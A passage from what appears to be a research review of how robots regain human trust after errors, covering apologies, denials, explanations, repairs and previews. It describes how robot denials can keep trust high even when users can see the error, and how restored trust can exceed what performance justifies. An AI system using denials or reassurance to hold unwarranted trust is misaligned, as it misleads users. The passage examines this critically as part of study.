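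*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2016) appears to describe the same deployment. The researchers collected data at six points and found that users' opinions of the robot fell at first and later rose. They say this fits the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something more as it becomes familiar. Averages can also rise because unhappy users drop out. For example, if six owners rate a robot 6 and four rate it 2, the average is 4.4, and it rises to 6 when those four stop answering.

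Users' opinions of a robot in the first weeks may be a poor guide to who will still use it after six months. In *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2017) treat acceptance as changing with experience, based on 97 interviews from a six-month home study.

Neither these studies nor the 2025 studies of dancers, logistics staff and the Nao robot isolate the effect of a preference mismatch. A robot that keeps ignoring what its owner wants will probably seem less relevant to her, but so will one that works perfectly when she doesn't need it. Tabatabaei and colleagues listed longer studies in homes and workplaces as future work in 2026, and Naderi and colleagues want trials lasting days or weeks on real building sites.

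To isolate the effect, researchers could lend households two versions of the same robot arm, one with a feature for something the household cares about and one without. Both versions would have to fail equally often and do equal damage, so the version with the feature would have to fail in some other way, such as by losing its grip. If more households then stopped using the version without the feature, the failure rate couldn't explain the difference.

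## Experiments on restoring trust

After a robot fails, it can say something about the failure, or someone can change what caused it. A missing feature calls for a change, but researchers have mostly tested what robots say, and none of the robots in their experiments gained a feature it had lacked. The experiments support the last links in the chain, because they measure how a robot's response affects people's trust in it or their willingness to use it.

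### Speaking up after an error

The experiment closest to an owner's situation comes from the group that studied small and big errors by kitchen robots. For *How Do Different Modes of Verbal Expressiveness...*, Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) had 176 people remotely demonstrate their food-preparation preferences to a humanoid robot. The robot made an error at the end of the session in two of the three conditions. One version of the robot was silent, another talked but ignored any error, and a third talked and acknowledged, apologised for and justified any error.

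When the robot made an error, participants were significantly more willing to use it in the future if it talked, regardless of how, than if it was silent. When it made no error, they preferred the silent robot.

Both results compare the apology with silence, so they don't show that apologizing helped more than speaking without addressing the error. The apology also combined several parts. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six that an apology can have: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. Only the offer and the promise concern what the robot will do next. Participants also had no further round to see whether the robot had changed, and the researchers measured intention to use the robot, which can stay high without trust if someone needs the help.

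The preference for silence after a good performance creates a problem for a robot that lacks a feature. The coffee robot counts carrying coffee over the laptop as a success, so it would stay silent when it should respond. It would need another signal, such as a push that its learned preferences don't account for, to detect when a response is needed.

### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

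*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) explains how the four most common responses are supposed to work. The coffee robot's lines here are invented.

| Response | What the coffee robot might say | Supposed effect on its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I went over your laptop." | She forgives |
| Denial | "I took the right route. Something else went wrong." | She blames something else |
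| Explanation | "I have no way to take laptops into account." | She understands the cause |
| Promise | "I'll go round it next time." | She looks ahead and forgets |

Esterwood and his colleague Lionel Robert compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises as ways for a robot to restore trust after an error. In their simulated warehouse, a robot picks boxes and a person checks each box's serial number against a screen. When the robot presents the wrong box, it slows the team down and may lose it points. In an experiment with 240 people, the robot made three such errors and responded to them with one of the four strategies. None fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials were consistently the least effective.

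The researchers measured these beliefs only once, at the end, so the experiment can't show whether a response worked after the first error and then lost its effect. In a related study that measured trust around each error, the responses made a significant difference only after the second error. Esterwood takes this as early evidence that repetition matters, but doesn't explain how.

In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023), Esterwood and Robert then asked whether an apology works better on people who think a robot can feel. They assigned 400 people to five groups of 80. In three groups, the robot picked the wrong box three times out of ten and responded with an apology in one group, a denial in another and a promise to do better in the third. In the fourth group, the robot made the same errors but said nothing, and in the fifth it made no errors. Before the task, everyone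 rated how capable the robot was of conscious experience, such as emotions or pain.

For each extra point on that rating, the change in trust after an error was 0.44 points more favourable with an apology, 0.32 with a denial and 0.15 with silence. With a promise, the rating made almost no difference (−0.01). The researchers conclude that apologies and denials both work better on people who attribute experience to the robot. The evidence for denials is weaker (p = 0.147), because only the apology's slope differed significantly from the slope for silence (p = 0.025). The researchers also measured people's views of the robot instead of changing them, so people who attribute experience to it may differ from others in other ways.

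This experiment gave no clear sign that the responses became less effective with repeated errors. Letting their effects vary from one error to the next didn't significantly improve the statistical model. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that no response fully restored trust after three errors, but a response can help a little each time and still leave trust below where it began.

Esterwood and Robert point out that making robots seem more capable of feeling could be deceptive. It might also backfire, since in another of their studies people saw less integrity in a human-like robot than in a machine-like one when the robots offered apologies, denials or promises.

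### A delivery robot that fails one time in four

The warehouse experiments compared people's answers to questionnaires. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, inferred trust mainly from what people did. In an online game, participants sorted medicines in a hospital and decided 60 times whether to send a robot out on its own or steer it themselves. A robot sent out on its own failed 25% of the time. After each failure it gave one of four messages:

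- a short explanation, such as having mixed up the room numbers;
- a long explanation, which also said that someone had fixed the fault or was fixing it;
- an apology combined with a promise that it wouldn't happen again;
- a denial that blamed wrong room information or an absent recipient.

The researchers assumed that a person's trust is either low or high at any moment and can't be observed directly. They used participants' choices to estimate how likely each event was to move someone from one state to the other. Participants with high trust sent the robot alone at least 91% of the time, and those with low trust did so about half the time.

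| Event | Chance that low trust becomes high | Chance that high trust stays high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Failure, long explanation | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0 | 0.83 |
| Failure, denial | 0 | 0.88 |

A single successful delivery had a 0.21 probability of restoring trust, about twice that of the best message and five times that of an apology with a promise. A distrustful person would still need three successes in a row for an even chance of recovering trust.

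These figures come from the pooled choices of only 16 people, so the gap between 0.10 and 0.04 could well be noise. Every failure came with a message, so the study can't show that any of the messages was better than none. The model's estimates did rise with participants' own trust ratings, which supports interpreting the hidden state as trust.

The long explanation told participants that staff had cleaned the camera or were correcting the power settings. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that hearing about these fixes reassured them, so the explanation's advantage may have little to do with its length. Being reassured by such a claim is sensible when the claim is true.

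### What denial preserves

Denial, in which the robot blames somebody else, was the best message for keeping high trust, but it did not help to regain lost trust. Which effect matters more depends on how often people lose trust. If a participant always sends the robot and it always responds to failure in the same way, the estimates above imply that she would have high trust 84% of the time with denials, 79% with short explanations, 74% with long explanations and 67% with apologies and promises, even though all four robots fail equally often. A designer who wanted only the highest average trust would therefore choose denial.

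Denial was the weakest response in the warehouse experiments. This result probably differed from the delivery game's partly because warehouse participants could see the serial number on the screen, so they knew the robot had picked the wrong box when it denied doing so. In the delivery game, participants could not see whether a patient had been in the room. Each delivery also introduced a robot with a new name, so participants never heard the same robot make excuses week after week, as an owner would. *WSM-Aware HRI (2026)* cites experiments in which denial did worse than saying nothing.

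Research on people suggests that the effect of an apology also depends on the accusation. *Promises and Lies (2014)* describes an experiment in which a job candidate was accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology led to more trust than a denial when the candidate was accused of incompetence, but a denial led to more trust when the accusation was dishonesty. People seem more willing to forgive an admitted lack of skill than admitted bad motives. Kox and colleagues' simulated soldiers fit this pattern, since blaming a weak sensor restored their perceived benevolence and confessing to a choice lowered it further.

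Mangalindan and colleagues advise against deceptive denials but don't object to a robot truthfully saying that the fault lay elsewhere. Their advice doesn't cover the case where the robot's reward function is missing a feature. The coffee robot took the better route according to its reward function, so "I didn't make a mistake" would be accurate as far as the robot can measure. But its owner would hear a denial of something she had just watched. She can check this denial as easily as she could check a serial number, so it would probably reduce her trust in the robot, and she might also conclude that the robot doesn't care.

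### Explaining a refusal as it happens

A robot can explain a failure as it happens. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the player called for help and the robot didn't come for 30 seconds. It told half of the players only "I'm busy," and told the others that it had to help someone evacuate the building first. In both groups, the robot was helping someone where the player couldn't see, and it behaved the same way for the rest of the game.

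| Trust rating (1 to 10) | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial loss of trust, but by the end of the experiment trust had almost fully recovered in the group that received it, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.026). Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal at once and only later think about the reason for it. A designer who measured trust only right after the explanation would have concluded that it had almost no effect.

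A longer questionnaire gave weaker evidence that explanations help. Between the start and the end of the game, trust fell by 6.35 points with "I'm busy" and by 5.79 with the explanation. The researchers take this as support for explanations because only the first fall was significant, but it was barely so, and the two falls are nearly the same size. "I'm busy" is also a curt thing to say to someone in a fire, so some of the explanation's benefit might come from avoiding rudeness.

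This explanation worked for a robot that had put a stranger's safety above the player's request, a choice most people would agree with once they knew the reason. The hurried partner in Kox and colleagues' study made things worse by giving its reason. Which reason a robot gives seems to matter at least as much as whether it gives one.

An explanation of a mismatch would often be unwelcome. If the coffee robot explained its route in terms of its features, it could say only that the route was short and kept well away from its owner. That would be true and possibly useful, because she might notice that the robot hadn't mentioned her laptop. But she might just as easily conclude that the robot had considered her laptop and judged a short trip more important.

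### Doing something else instead

In the experiments so far, the robot responded mostly with words. *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) also had the robot take action to address the problem. REX stands for repair and explanation, where a repair is an alternative way of doing what the user asked. For example, someone asks a robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter, but another member of the household has told it not to use the counter because of wet paint, so the robot puts them on the table.

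In the online part of the study, 162 people each read about one of six such situations. They saw four versions of the robot's response in random order and rated their trust on Jian's 12-item scale after each. They also wrote about whether the robot's action was appropriate and whether the explanation was helpful.

| What the robot did | Responses calling the action appropriate | Responses calling the explanation helpful |
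|---|---|---|
| Nothing, without explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Alternative action, naming the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58% |
| Alternative action, with the reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Alternative action, with reasons for the conflict and the action | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Trust was significantly higher in all three versions with an alternative action than when the robot did nothing. It was also higher when the robot gave reasons than when it only named the type of conflict. The action was the same in the last three rows, so the rise in approval from 47.5% to 76.5% must come from the explanations.

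The first increase in trust is harder to interpret because the robot that did nothing also explained nothing. The online study therefore can't show how much trust the action would have earned by itself, or how people would have rated a robot that did nothing but explained why. An in-person study with 24 people and a physical robot included an alternative action without an explanation, but the researchers relied on interviews and didn't use a trust scale.

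Some of the alternative actions failed in a way that resembles a feature mismatch. One robot was asked to walk the dogs, which it physically couldn't do, so it opened the back door to let them play outside. Of the people who read about this, 65% considered it inappropriate, because the dogs might run off and anyone might come in. Another robot was supposed to fill the dining-room vase with flowers from the garden but took them from the living-room vase, which left its user with another task. Both robots chose the action that most closely matched the request on the features they considered, but users cared about something else. A robot that tries to make up for one failure can therefore cause another if it chooses the repair using the same incomplete set of features.

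A more basic difference between the wet paint and the coffee robot's laptop is that the robots in all these stories detected a conflict, whereas a robot with no laptop feature doesn't detect that it has anything to repair.

### How an apology invites the next failure

An apology can make an owner less careful without making the robot any safer. If it persuades her to stop moving her laptop out of the way, she loses her only protection, because the robot's reward function hasn't changed. A promise is worse because the robot may break it. If the laptop is in the way on one day in five, at random, a robot that promises never to cross it again has a 79% chance of doing so within a week. *WSM-Aware HRI* describes research in which trust fell more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler responses.

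The apology also provides very little evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that an update has given the robot a laptop feature. If the robot apologises after every failure, with or without the update, an apology should not change her estimate. Neither should ten perfect deliveries with the laptop beside her, since the old robot would have managed those too. One delivery under the conditions that caused the failure is better evidence than any number of these easier ones. If she moves the laptop and the robot goes round it, which the old robot would have done only 5% of the time, her estimate should rise to 95%.

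The delivery game shows that restored trust can exceed what a robot's performance justifies. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand earned 30. With a success rate of 75%, sending it alone earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points. To maximize their delivery score, participants should have steered it themselves every time, and trusted it only if it succeeded in more than 87% of deliveries. Each message that restored their trust therefore made them more likely to choose the worse option. This was true even of the long explanation, which said that staff had cleaned or adjusted something to fix the problem, because the success rate stayed at 75%.

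Esterwood and Robert warn that an effective trust repair from a robot that can't do better may lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023) reports their advice that a robot should be sure it has mastered a task before it tries to regain trust. A robot that is missing a feature should therefore learn the feature first, for instance by asking for feature traces when β is low. But the robot also has to know when it has mastered the task, and because the coffee robot would pass any test it set for itself, someone else has to choose the test.

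### Letting the user see and change what the robot learned

A designer could also give the owner ways to find or correct the mismatch, ideally before the next cup. There is little evidence on whether this restores trust, partly because researchers often measured other outcomes.

The most direct option is to show the user what the robot has learned. In 2022, Moorman and colleagues proposed comparing an apology, an explanation that doesn't admit fault, and a high-level narration of what the robot is learning, but their paper reports no results. Of the three, only the narration could alert a user before anything goes wrong. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues showed people pictures of the features those people had taught, but asked about learning rather than trust. In the experiment that let teachers see iCub's camera view, both teaching and learning improved.

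The robot's display can affect its user's trust. While the laptop is still beside its owner, the coffee robot makes no mistakes, and the message "I've learned to take the long way round" would only reassure her. If the display instead read "I prefer short routes and I keep away from you", she would see that the robot hadn't learned to avoid the laptop, and her trust should fall before it had failed. A study that counted higher trust as success would score the misleading display above the accurate one.

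Asking the user before acting seems an obvious safeguard, and people want it when the stakes are high. In *REX*'s in-person study, five of the eight participants who dealt with safety risks felt that the robot should involve the user rather than start repairs on its own. This evidence comes from interviews, so it reflects preferences rather than measured trust. Deciding when to ask is difficult. A robot that asks only when two routes score about the same would not ask in the coffee example, because its learned scores strongly favour the short route. It would also have to account for uncertainty about whether the features behind those scores are adequate.

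A preview avoids that problem because the owner compares the planned path with what she cares about, including things the robot can't measure. It also takes less effort than supervision. In the earlier example, watching a delivery took 1 point of effort, and an unwatched failure, which happened one time in five, counted as 10. If glancing at a preview takes 0.3 points and she catches nine bad routes in ten, her average is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5 points per delivery, not counting the work of redirecting the arm, compared with 2 points if she leaves the robot alone.

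Neither asking nor previewing guarantees trust, though. Participants in the town search could turn down every recommendation, yet their trust in a badly matched robot stayed low. People apparently hold bad proposals against a robot even when they can veto them. The Michigan group measured trust but never compared a robot that asked with one that acted, so its experiments can't show how much the veto itself affected trust. Participants in Bobu and colleagues' correction study had a kind of preview because they saw the faulty path first, but the survey didn't measure trust.

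Adjustable settings let the owner control the weights. Canal and colleagues gave participants such settings but measured trust only once, so their study can't show whether having them affected trust. People who chose their own exercises saw the exercise robot as less competent, so having control doesn't always improve someone's opinion of a robot. A slider also covers only the features the designer thought of. For example, no setting on a "keep away from me" slider would make the coffee robot protect its owner's laptop in both places.

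She could also teach the robot differently. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach a robot arm three tasks by guiding it by hand, with a joystick and with hand gestures. The robot then replayed each recording several times.

| Successful replays | Guiding by hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
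| Measuring with a probe | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| Wrapping a cable | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |

The researchers asked participants how much they trusted the learned behaviour but did not report the answers, only results on performance, workload and preference. Everyone found guiding by hand the easiest, and five of the eight would choose it for similar tasks, although it had the lowest success rate with the peg. It was also the least frustrating method (2.14 out of 7, compared with 3.57 for the joystick). In the earlier experiment with scripted failures, guiding the arm by hand left people with a lower opinion of themselves than the other methods did, so the method that feels easiest may not best protect a teacher's confidence when the robot fails.

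Vanc and colleagues tested whether the robot could repeat a recorded movement under the same conditions as the demonstration. When the peg moved, the participant gave a new demonstration. The typical failures were slipping grasps, poor alignment and unfinished movements, and few came from misunderstanding the goal, so a better teaching method here means one that leads to fewer execution errors. Even if the coffee robot's owner guided the arm around her laptop precisely and the robot replayed the movement perfectly, she would still have to teach it again whenever she moved the laptop.
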